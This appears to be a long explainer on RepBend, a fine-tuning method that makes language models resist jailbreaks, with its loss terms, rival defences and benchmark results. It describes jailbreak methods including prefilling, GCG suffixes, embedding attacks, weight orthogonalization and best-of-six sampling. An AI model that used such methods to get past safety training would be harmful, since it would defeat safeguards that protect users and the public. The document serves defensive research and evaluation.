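# Representation Bending (RepBend): fine-tuning a language model to resist jailbreaks by moving its harmful activations

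## What is RepBend, and what problem was it built to solve?

RepBend, short for representation bending, is a way of fine-tuning a language model to make it harder to trick into writing harmful text. Fine-tuning is extra training for a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Most safety fine-tuning targets the model's output, rewarding refusals and penalising harmful answers. RepBend instead targets the numbers the model computes before it produces each word. It moves the numbers for harmful text far from their original values and keeps the numbers for harmless text where they were.

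Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced RepBend in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, which they posted online in April 2025 and presented that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. They reported that the method cut successful attacks by up to 95%. The ten researchers were mainly at Seoul National University, Yonsei University and the company AIM Intelligence.

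### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model has a stack of layers between its input and output. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads these vectors, mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to what was there before. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation, or representation, hence the "Rep" in RepBend. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, each of these vectors has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, so anything that shapes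 the next word has to pass through the activations.

A model's weights are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards, while its activations are computed afresh for every text. RepBend changes the weights so that the model computes different activations.

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so RepBend uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000 at rank 16, the setting in the RepBend experiments. After training, developers can permanently add BA into W, and the model runs as fast as it did before.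 Because W is frozen, the original model M also remains available during training for comparison with the tuned model M'.

### Jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets such a model to comply anyway.

Black-box attacks use only the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker might wrap the request in a role-play, or have another language model rewrite it to be more persuasive. White-box attacks also use some access to the model's internals, which anyone has once the weights are free to download. GCG, for example, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a compliant answer more likely when added to the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer ("Sure, here is") and lets the model continue. Yousefpour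 and colleagues class prefilling as white-box, though some commercial services have let any customer do it. An embedding attack alters the vectors that go into the first layer instead of the words of the request. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) regard embedding attacks as unrealistically strong and use them to represent the worst case. Their method, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is the closest predecessor of RepBend.

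The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with under a given attack. A lower ASR is safer. An automatic judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as compliance, so the ASR depends on the judge as well as the attack.

### The case against the earlier remedies

Yousefpour and colleagues argue that existing defences either address specific threats and fail on new attacks, or need extra components around the model. Most of the evidence for this predates their paper, and it is stronger for some defences than for others.

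In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, which had no safety training. The researchers ran both versions on the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each token, using KL divergence (zero when two distributions agree). Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model behaved much like the base one.

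In another experiment, Qi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but only 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than an opening phrase. When the researchers instead prefilled the start of a harmful answer, the ASR of safety-trained models rose from near zero to above 50% as they added more tokens. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example refusals don't start them partway through a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what it would have written after a worse opening.

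This is an argument against refusal training as developers usually did it, but training on outputs can reach deeper into an answer. Qi and colleagues also trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made common attacks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further by adding stages to preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the paper's measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard form.

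Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to refuse them, but the model can remain vulnerable to other attacks. Zou and colleagues tested R2D2, a model trained against GCG. R2D2 complied with 7.8% of harmful requests under GCG, but with 46.9% under prefilling and 59.9% under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. R2D2 also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, while a comparable Mistral model scored 7.60, although the two models differ in more than their adversarial training.

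Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs. Zou and colleagues call them cumbersome and note that sophisticated attackers still get through. A filter also leaves the model itself unchanged, which matters most for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. This is much less of a problem for a company that serves its model only through its own website.

### Steering a model while it runs

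RepBend joins two lines of work, the older of which is activation steering. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model using a single pair of prompts and no training. They recorded the model's activations at one layer for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. They multiplied the resulting vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model processed another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model went on to call the reader beautiful. A wedding vector, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

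A vector from a single pair is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. One of the behaviours was refusal. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the refusal vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56.

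These numbers suggest that refusal corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that simple arithmetic can move the activations along it. In this test, though, steering weakened refusal more than it strengthened it. Using larger multipliers didn't solve the problem, because Panickssery and colleagues found that they degraded the text. Steering also works only while somebody applies it, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave the vector out or flip its sign.

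Yousefpour and colleagues also use a difference between activations, but they put it in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Training then changes the model's weights, so the model doesn't need an added vector when it runs.

### Training on activations

Before RepBend, other researchers had already trained models using objectives defined on their activations. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described techniques for reading high-level concepts such as honesty from a model's activations and for controlling its behaviour through them. Two methods from 2024 built on that work, and the RepBend paper treats both as direct rivals.

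Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed throughout training. On each token of hazardous text, the loss penalises the squared distance between the tuned model's activation at one chosen layer and the vector c·u, where c is a large number that makes the target vector long. Later layers then receive large vectors that they cannot easily process. A second term penalises drift from the original activations on harmless text. In Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing would give 25%), while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

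Some of the damage doesn't show in the average, though. Li and colleagues saw large losses in ordinary virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) later showed that a single word from the "forgotten" material in an otherwise innocent question can make such a model misbehave.

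Circuit breakers do not use RMU's random target. Zou and colleagues feed the same harmful text to the original model M and the tuned model M' and compare the two activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss penalises only similarity above zero. Training therefore turns the harmful activation until it is at right angles to its original direction, which should make it of little use to later layers. As in RMU, another term keeps activations on harmless text where they were.

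Llama 3 already refused most plain harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer was a poor way to bring out the internal state that the researchers wanted to break. They removed the requests, trained on the harmful answers alone, and added ordinary refusals to the texts whose activations training should preserve. Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average attack success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's MT-Bench score barely changed.

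The RepBend experiments also compare it with two other methods that don't use activations in the loss. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), is preference training with only the bad examples, and it makes unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) proposed task arithmetic, in which developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, calculate how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original weights.

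### The bet

Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, and no training set will contain them all. But every successful jailbreak ends with the model writing harmful text, and Zou and colleagues argue that the internal state that produces this text doesn't depend on the attack used. If they are right, a developer needs a good sample of harmful answers but doesn't need a catalogue of attacks. Attacking the model also becomes harder, because a harmful answer takes many steps to write and a disruption at any step can ruin it.

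RepBend adopts this reasoning and its assumption that harmful text has an internal signature distinct enough for training to disrupt it without affecting harmless text. RMU's losses in virology are a reason to doubt that assumption. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives more mixed evidence. When its researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text very clearly, and more so the further the answer had gone. The activations of the answer's own tokens, which circuit breakers and RepBend train on, gave a much weaker signal. The approach could still work, since training may strengthen a faint separation. If it does, the wording of an attack should matter far less, and even an attacker who writes the first sentence of the model's answer should get nothing useful from what the model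 writes next.

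## How does the loss function change the model?

RepBend trains the model on three kinds of text: harmful requests with harmful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with ordinary answers. Yousefpour and colleagues classify a text as safe or unsafe by its answer, so a refusal to explain bomb-making is safe text even though the request is harmful.

### One training step

At each step, the frozen original model M and the tuned model M' process the same texts, and the difference between their activations measures how far training has moved M'. A step goes like this:

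1. Draw some safe texts, both refusals and ordinary answers, and compute v_s = M'(text) − M(text).
2. Draw some harmful requests with harmful answers, and compute v_u = M'(text) − M(text).
3. Draw some harmful requests with either kind of answer, and collect the activations that M' computes for them in a set, A_u.
4. Calculate the loss and adjust the LoRA matrices to lower it.

The loss is:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·cos_sim(A_u) + γ·KL(M | M')

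The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and α, β and γ are positive weights that the developer chooses. The cosine term is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of activations in A_u. The last term is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of M and M' on safe text. The printed algorithm places the loss after the loop, but the explanation beside it describes minimizing the loss over a fixed number of steps, so the loss must be computed inside the loop.

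The activations come from the residual stream at the end of each layer. Yousefpour and colleagues also tried three other points inside the layer and saw little difference.

### What each term does

The term ½‖v_s‖ is zero when M' produces the same activations as M on safe text, and it grows as their activations diverge. Without this term, only the KL term would protect safe text, and the KL term compares the models' outputs but not their intermediate layers. The paper doesn't report a test of this case.

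The loss includes the term −α‖v_u‖, where v_u is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmful answer. This term lowers the loss as those activations move away from their original values in any direction. Activation steering instead compares one model's activations on two prompts, so a steering vector has a specific direction, such as toward refusal.

The cosine term lowers the loss when the activations in A_u, which come from both refusals and harmful answers, point in the same direction. Since ½‖v_s‖ keeps the refusals' activations near their original values, most of the change is in the harmful answers' activations, which move toward those of the refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues describe the result as a single "refusal-like" direction, and they added the term so that the model would refuse consistently instead of producing random text.

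The RepBend experiments varied one loss weight at a time, starting from six random combinations of settings. When the weight β was zero, Llama 3 8B was much less safe. A small positive β restored its safety, and larger values made little further difference. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

The cosine term has a surprisingly large effect. An average cosine can't exceed 1, so at the published setting of β = 0.1 the term can lower the loss by at most 0.1, while the distance term has no such limit. The first training step may partly explain this. LoRA starts with M' identical to M, so v_s and v_u are both zero, and training software usually treats the slope of a vector's length at zero as zero. The KL term also has zero slope there, so only the cosine term changes the weights at that step. The distance term can then amplify the movement. Yousefpour and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

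The KL term, weighted by γ, keeps the model's outputs on safe text close to the original ones. With γ at zero, Llama 3 refused more of the requests in XSTest that are harmless but alarmingly worded, such as how to kill a Python process. A large γ raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, presumably because keeping the outputs close to the originals limits how much the model can change. Yousefpour and colleagues recommend a small value above zero. They found that an α of 0.25 to 0.5 best balanced safety and helpfulness on Llama 3.

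### The published recipe

The training data comes from three public collections, with 10,000 samples from each:

- WildGuardMix has plain and adversarial requests, with both harmful and harmless answers.
- WildJailbreak supplied harmful requests, each of which Yousefpour and colleagues paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. An uncensored open model, PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a, wrote the compliant answers.
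- UltraChat has ordinary conversations, which help to preserve the model's general abilities.

RepBend's training data includes some jailbreak wording, although the argument for training on activations implies that developers may not need it.

The main experiments used α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, so the loss term that preserves activations on safe text has the same weight as the term that moves activations on harmful text. The LoRA matrices covered every linear layer. Training took 300 steps for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

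RepBend computes the distance term v_s over all layers, but computes v_u only from layer 20 onward in 32-layer models. Yousefpour and colleagues expected the middle and later layers to matter most for producing the output. Consistent with this, targeting later layers gave the lowest attack success rate in their tests on Mistral, though it also took more tuning to preserve the model's general ability.

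The search for these settings took sixteen GPUs 60 hours. It covered five values for each of the three weights, three batch sizes, three learning rates and four training lengths, which makes 4,500 possible combinations, not counting the choice of layers. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights, and they don't claim to have found the best ones. However, they reused the same weights and target layers for two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B, and tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps.

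### Turning an activation and moving it away

The push on harmful activations is where RepBend differs most from circuit breakers. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the circuit-breaker loss as:

α‖h_b − h'_b‖² + β·ReLU(cos_sim(h_h, h'_h))

Here h is an activation in the original model, and h' is the matching activation in the tuned model. The subscript b marks harmless (benign) text, and the subscript h marks harmful text. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights α and β have different roles here than in RepBend.

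Suppose a harmful activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and training moves it to (−4, 3). The new vector is at right angles to the old one, so the cosine between them is 0 and circuit breaking stops moving the activation. Stretching the new vector to (−40, 30) leaves the cosine at 0 and the circuit-breaker loss unchanged, but it increases the distance from (3, 4) from 7.1 to 50.2. At α = 0.5, this lowers RepBend's distance term from −3.5 to −25.1.

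Each part of a layer normalises the vector before using it, which removes most of the effect of its length, so (−4, 3) and (−40, 30) give the next layer nearly the same input. The extra distance may still help by making the change harder to undo. A later layer that added (7, 1) to the residual stream would turn (−4, 3) back into (3, 4), the original harmful activation. Adding (7, 1) to (−40, 30) gives (−33, 31), which is still almost at right angles to the original, with a cosine of 0.11.

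An activation can also move a long way without changing direction. Moving (3, 4) to (30, 40) covers a distance of 45, which RepBend's distance term rewards heavily, though the vector's direction is unchanged. Circuit breaking would give that move its maximum penalty. RepBend relies on its cosine term to make this less likely by drawing harmful activations toward refusals.

### A loss with no floor

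Simko and colleagues criticize this design because the distance term, −α‖v_u‖, has no lower limit. The other three terms each have a lowest possible value, but this one can always fall further if the harmful activations move further out. The loss therefore has no minimum that would show that training is complete. They argue that RepBend needs careful stopping rules as a result, and that its loss weights are hard to keep in balance.

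In practice, the ½‖v_s‖ and KL terms slow the movement. The same LoRA matrices process harmful and harmless text, so a change that moves harmful activations far will usually disturb harmless ones too, which raises both terms. This effect weakens as the model gets better at separating the two kinds of text. The developer therefore controls the distance through the number of training steps, and the published recipe needed a different number for each of its two main models.

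They also criticize the loss for having no term that directly keeps harmful and harmless activations apart. RepBend moves each harmful activation away from its own earlier value, which doesn't guarantee moving it away from the activations of harmless text. If some harmless text already had the activation (−4, 3), the move in the example would give the harmful text the same activation. An exact match is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the loss doesn't rule out a near match.

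Simko and colleagues compare the three losses by the properties that each one directly encourages:

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activations stay near their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations leave their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful and harmless activations stay apart | No | No | Yes |

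### The triplet loss

Their remedy comes from face recognition, where a triplet loss teaches a network to place two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people. The loss compares an anchor with a positive example, which should be near it, and a negative example, which should be far away:

ReLU(distance to positive − distance to negative + margin)

Once the negative is further away than the positive by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the pushing stops.

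For harmful text, the anchor is the tuned model's activation, the positive is the average of the tuned harmful activations in the batch, and the negative is the original activation for the same text. In the earlier example, if the margin is 20 and the anchor is at the average, the loss at (−4, 3) is 0 − 7.1 + 20 = 12.9, so training keeps pushing the activation away from the original. At (−40, 30), the sum is negative, so the loss is zero.

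A corresponding loss for harmless text keeps each activation closer to its original value than to the harmful average, again by a margin, which adds a separation that RepBend lacks. Simko and colleagues also keep a KL term and measure distance with a mix of straight-line distance and cosine, so that both length and direction count. They set the margins at 500 for harmless text and 1,500 for harmful text and trained for 1,100 steps, more than twice as many as RepBend used on the same Llama model.

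One version adds adversarial training inside the model. Because safety-trained models refuse most plain harmful requests, Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers alone. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small module at a random layer and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. About 30% of the harmful activations used in training come from the model under this attack.

They also prove that RepBend, without its KL term, is a special case of their loss. The two match when their loss omits the separation from harmless text, uses cosine distance to the positive and straight-line distance to the negative, and has an arbitrarily large margin. The quantity inside ReLU then never reaches zero, so the push never ends. The proof simplifies RepBend a little by filling A_u with only harmful activations, while the actual algorithm also includes refusals.

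The missing floor looks like the more serious of the two criticisms. Simko and colleagues trained a version with a margin but no separation term, and it performed about as well overall as their full loss. That version also used different weights, distances and training lengths from the published RepBend model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

### Do harmful and harmless activations move apart?

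Yousefpour and colleagues measured whether RepBend separates harmful activations from harmless ones. They recorded the activations at every layer of Llama 3 8B, before and after RepBend, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The average distance between the harmful and harmless activations was larger after training, especially in the later layers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how little two distributions overlap, was also larger.

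RepBend can evidently separate harmful from harmless activations without a loss term for it. This answers part of the criticism, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from one of the collections used in training, and an average over 1,000 prompts is weak evidence about harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Some of the increase in distance is also expected, because pushing harmful activations outward while holding harmless ones still tends to widen the gap. The divergence is better evidence because it compares whole distributions. But harmful and harmless prompts already form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the original model's last layer, so RepBend widened an existing difference.

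Simko and colleagues also measured whether the displacement persists when the text's format changes. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, randomly capitalised the letters or translated the text into five languages, and compared how far each defence moved the activations for the altered and unaltered versions. A ratio of 1 means that the activations for the altered text moved just as far, and a ratio near 0 means that they barely moved. RepBend's lowest ratio for each request averaged 0.70 by straight-line distance and 0.64 by cosine distance. Circuit breakers averaged 0.63 and 0.49, and the full triplet loss did somewhat better than both defences. RepBend's effect therefore carries over to unfamiliar formats fairly well, though it weakens.

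### What happens in the layers

Yousefpour and colleagues also looked at individual answers with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough view of how a prediction forms from layer to layer.

In response to one test prompt, the original Llama 3 8B wrote a deceptive email with the subject line "You Won't Believe What's Waiting for You Inside!" Its confidence in each token rose sharply in the later layers. The RepBend model refused, and its last layers were highly confident in the words of the refusal. When the researchers forced it to begin with the opening words of the subject line, it continued with random tokens and had low confidence in them.

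A request for an article linking Mexican immigration to crime produced the same pattern. For comparison, Yousefpour and colleagues forced the original model to begin that answer with a refusal, and it kept refusing. An ordinary model tends to continue whatever text it receives, so the breakdown in the RepBend model results from the training.

These two examples come from one model, so they can't show how often the breakdown happens, but they fit the design of the loss. When the model generates its own opening, it refuses, which is the direction the cosine term trains it toward. A forced opening puts it partway into a harmful answer, where the distance term has pushed the activations far from anything the later layers can turn into sensible text. Yousefpour and colleagues suspect that the balance between refusal and garbled text depends on the starting model. In their view, Mistral produced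 more garbled text than Llama 3 because it was less safe to begin with and so needed heavier bending.

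## How well does it resist jailbreaks?

In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, RepBend cut the average attack success rate of Mistral 7B from 60.64% to 3.25%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 34.00% to 3.13%. A second group's embedding attack on the released Llama 3 model succeeded on 73% of requests according to one judge and 39% according to another. The two groups used different attacks and counted successes differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

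### The original tests

Five of the eight tests were black-box. HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, supplied 320 undisguised harmful requests. WildGuardTest has 749 requests, some plain and some disguised. DAN and TrustLLM-Jailbreak are collections of ready-made jailbreak prompts, and PAP uses another language model to rewrite each request to be more persuasive. The three white-box tests were GCG, prefilling and an embedding attack. A classifier released with HarmBench judged the answers in every test except TrustLLM-Jailbreak, where GPT-4 judged them.

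Yousefpour and colleagues retrained the rival methods on their own equipment, and also tested models that the inventors of circuit breakers and R2D2 had released. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Model or defence | Mistral black-box | Mistral white-box | Mistral all | Llama 3 black-box | Llama 3 white-box | Llama 3 all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 46.49 | 84.23 | 60.64 | 14.11 | 67.15 | 34.00 |
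| NPO | 1.16 | 13.61 | 5.83 | 1.08 | 26.53 | 10.62 |
| RMU | 11.93 | 23.30 | 16.19 | 7.87 | 15.62 | 10.78 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 13.87 | 28.05 | 19.19 | 2.90 | 17.99 | 8.56 |
| Circuit breakers, released | 11.43 | 12.15 | 11.70 | 6.64 | 10.17 | 7.96 |
| R2D2, released | 17.00 | 33.23 | 23.09 | – | – | – |
| RepBend | 3.53 | 2.78 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.13 |

The advertised reduction of "up to 95%" is relative and comes from Mistral, where the average attack success rate fell from 60.64% to 3.25%, a 94.6% reduction. On Llama 3, the relative reduction was 90.8%.

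These averages weight all eight tests equally, so they depend on the mix of attacks. Most of Llama 3's improvement came from the white-box tests. The black-box column is more relevant to a company that serves Llama 3 only through its own website and doesn't let customers prefill answers. In that column, the rate fell from 14.11% to 3.00%.

RepBend leads its rivals in the white-box tests. NPO resisted black-box attacks better with both models, but it made them refuse far more harmless requests. When NPO was used on Llama 3, the white-box prefilling attack succeeded 20% of the time and the embedding attack 52%. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute this to NPO training only the model's outputs, which is consistent with the case for working on activations.

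RepBend and circuit breakers are closer than the averages suggest. The released version of circuit breakers is the fairer comparison because it resisted white-box attacks better than the retrained one. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 2.50% of the time against RepBend and 3.44% against the released circuit breakers, while prefilling succeeded 4.17% of the time against RepBend and 3.33% against circuit breakers. Nearly all of RepBend's white-box lead on that model therefore comes from the embedding attack, which succeeded 3.33% of the time against RepBend and about 24% against circuit breakers. On Mistral, RepBend had lower attack success rates in all three white-box tests, but the gap was again largest on the embedding attack (2.50% against 21.67%).

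RepBend's resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem to come merely from memorising its training data. Of the eight tests, only WildGuardTest resembles that data, and RepBend had its worst score there on both models (8.95% and 7.34%).

Yousefpour and colleagues also tested a simpler defense, putting a short safety instruction in front of each request. With this instruction alone, Llama 3 complied with 0.31% of HarmBench requests, the same rate as with RepBend, and 2.27% of WildGuardTest requests, a lower rate than with RepBend. The instruction worked poorly on Mistral, which still complied with 20% and 38% of requests on the two benchmarks. It also made both models refuse harmless requests more often, and anyone running an open model can leave it out.

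### Results outside the headline average

The appendix of the RepBend paper reports three more attacks, which don't count towards the 3% averages. The most damaging is a version of SCAV that alters the model's input vectors. It succeeded against the RepBend version of Mistral on 24% of HarmBench requests and 29% of WildGuardTest requests, and against the Llama 3 version on 39% and 32%. The untreated models complied with about 60% of requests. RepBend roughly halved the success rate, which is useful, but the rate is still far above the 3% averages. For another version of SCAV, which produces ordinary text, the success rate fell from 84% to zero on Mistral and from 76% to zero on Llama 3. The paper gives no SCAV results for rival defences.

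RepBend did much better against weight orthogonalization. This attack edits the model's weights to weaken its refusals, so it threatens only models whose weights an attacker can change. It succeeded against the untreated Llama 3 on 80% of HarmBench requests and 83% of WildGuardTest requests. RepBend cut these rates to 5.94% and 7.48%, compared with 33.75% and 30.95% for the released circuit breakers and 77% and 81% for NPO. One plausible reason is that RepBend damages harmful answers as well as encouraging refusals, so removing the refusal doesn't restore the answer. But circuit breakers have the same aim, so this can't be the whole explanation.

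RepBend and circuit breakers performed about equally on GuidedBench, the third addition. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, RepBend scored 3.50% on Mistral and 3.00% on Llama 3, while circuit breakers scored 4.50% and 2.50%.

RepBend also helped Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B, though less evenly. On plain HarmBench requests, the success rate fell from 11.56% to 6.56% for Gemma and from 17.19% to 7.50% for Qwen. On WildGuardTest, it fell from 28.70% to 1.34% for Gemma and from 33.11% to 6.67% for Qwen. Yousefpour and colleagues report no results for white-box attacks on these two models, so RepBend's main advantage, resistance to such attacks, remains untested on them.

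### An outside test of the released model

Simko and colleagues used requests from HarmBench to test the Llama 3 8B model that the RepBend team released, the released circuit-breaker model, and their own triplet models. For GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger variant of GCG that needs more compute, they made one attempt at each of 80 requests. For the embedding attack, they tried six settings on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful of the six answers.

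Two automatic judges scored the results. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes or no. The StrongREJECT classifier gives a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and Simko and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The first number in each cell below is the HarmBench success rate in percent, and the second is the StrongREJECT one:

| Llama 3 8B version | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding, best of six |
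|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.25 / 18.75 | 52.50 / 40.00 | 100.00 / 90.24 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.86 / 1.43 | 13.75 / 3.75 | 90.24 / 29.27 |
| RepBend | 2.86 / 0.00 | 11.25 / 6.25 | 73.17 / 39.02 |
| Triplet | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 65.85 / 12.20 |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.75 / 2.50 | 75.61 / 4.88 |

The GCG result is close to the 2.50% that Yousefpour and colleagues reported. It also shows that RepBend and circuit breakers resist text-based attacks about equally well. The gap between 11.25% and 13.75% under REINFORCE-GCG is only two requests out of 80, and the order reverses under StrongREJECT.

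The triplet models did best overall, but Simko and colleagues were proposing them as a replacement for RepBend, and they chose the attacks. The triplet models' advantage under the embedding attack also depends on the judge. The two models scored 66% and 76% when judged by HarmBench, with RepBend in between, but both were far safer than RepBend when judged by StrongREJECT. The judges could differ this way if the triplet models often began a compliant answer and then failed to write anything useful.

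### Why 3% and 73% can both be right

Yousefpour and colleagues reported a 3.33% success rate for their own embedding attack on Llama 3. The comparable figure from the other group is 73%. Both groups used the HarmBench classifier as the judge, so the choice of judge can't explain the difference.

Keeping the best of six attempts explains a good part of it. Averaged over the six settings, the embedding attack succeeded against RepBend 24.5% of the time by HarmBench and 8.5% by StrongREJECT. (A table in the main text of the triplet paper appears to swap the StrongREJECT success rates and scores; these figures follow the appendix.) Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general rule. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

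1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. The same calculation closely matches the RepBend result. As scored by StrongREJECT, the six settings had success rates between 2% and 20%. If the attempts were independent, trying each setting once would succeed at least once on 42% of requests, compared with the observed 39%.

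Best-of-six scoring is a reasonable test for an open model, since an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying. But its scores aren't comparable with scores from a single attempt.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the attack settings. By HarmBench, attacks on RepBend succeeded 37% of the time under the worst of the six settings and 2% under the best. The 2% setting succeeded on 90% of requests against the untreated model, so the low rate wasn't due to a weak attack. Had Simko and colleagues used only that setting, they would have confirmed the original finding and ranked RepBend above their own triplet model, where the attack succeeded 17% of the time.

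RepBend and circuit breakers were vulnerable to different attack settings. As scored by StrongREJECT, one setting succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. Testing a single setting can therefore make either defence look better. This makes RepBend's large lead in the original embedding test much less impressive, and that lead accounts for most of its white-box advantage over circuit breakers on Llama 3. The SCAV results, which come from the RepBend team, support the same conclusion.

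### What the judges disagree about

Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier tends to judge an answer by its opening, even when the rest is nonsense. This is a particular problem for RepBend, because its answers can break down after a forced opening. Some of the answers counted in the 73% are probably useless to an attacker, so 39% is likely closer to the real danger.

HarmBench can still judge ordinary responses well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses from ordinary chat models. StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. But when an ordinary chat model's answer starts out harmful, it usually continues that way, and nobody seems to have checked either judge against human labels on the half-garbled answers that these defences produce. Mu also used a version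 of StrongREJECT in which a large model follows written scoring instructions, while Simko and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model.

The disagreement can be much larger with cruder judges. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions.

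Whether RepBend or circuit breakers looks stronger under the embedding attack depends on the judge. Out of 41 requests, HarmBench counted 30 successes against RepBend and 37 against circuit breakers, while StrongREJECT counted 16 against RepBend and 12 against circuit breakers. With so few requests, neither difference shows which defence is stronger. Simko and colleagues didn't test RepBend under embedding attack on Mistral, so there is no independent check on the original 2.50% for that model.

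### Later tests, and attackers who adapt

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained RepBend from its official code as a baseline for another rival method. They ran the GCG attack directly on each defended model with 100 requests. RepBend cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% on Mistral, and from 5% to 4% on Llama 3, a difference of one request. They also tried 1,900 attack prompts developed on other models. These succeeded 1.9% of the time against Mistral with RepBend, compared with 34% without it. They succeeded 1.0% of the time against Llama 3 with RepBend, but that model was hardly vulnerable even without it.

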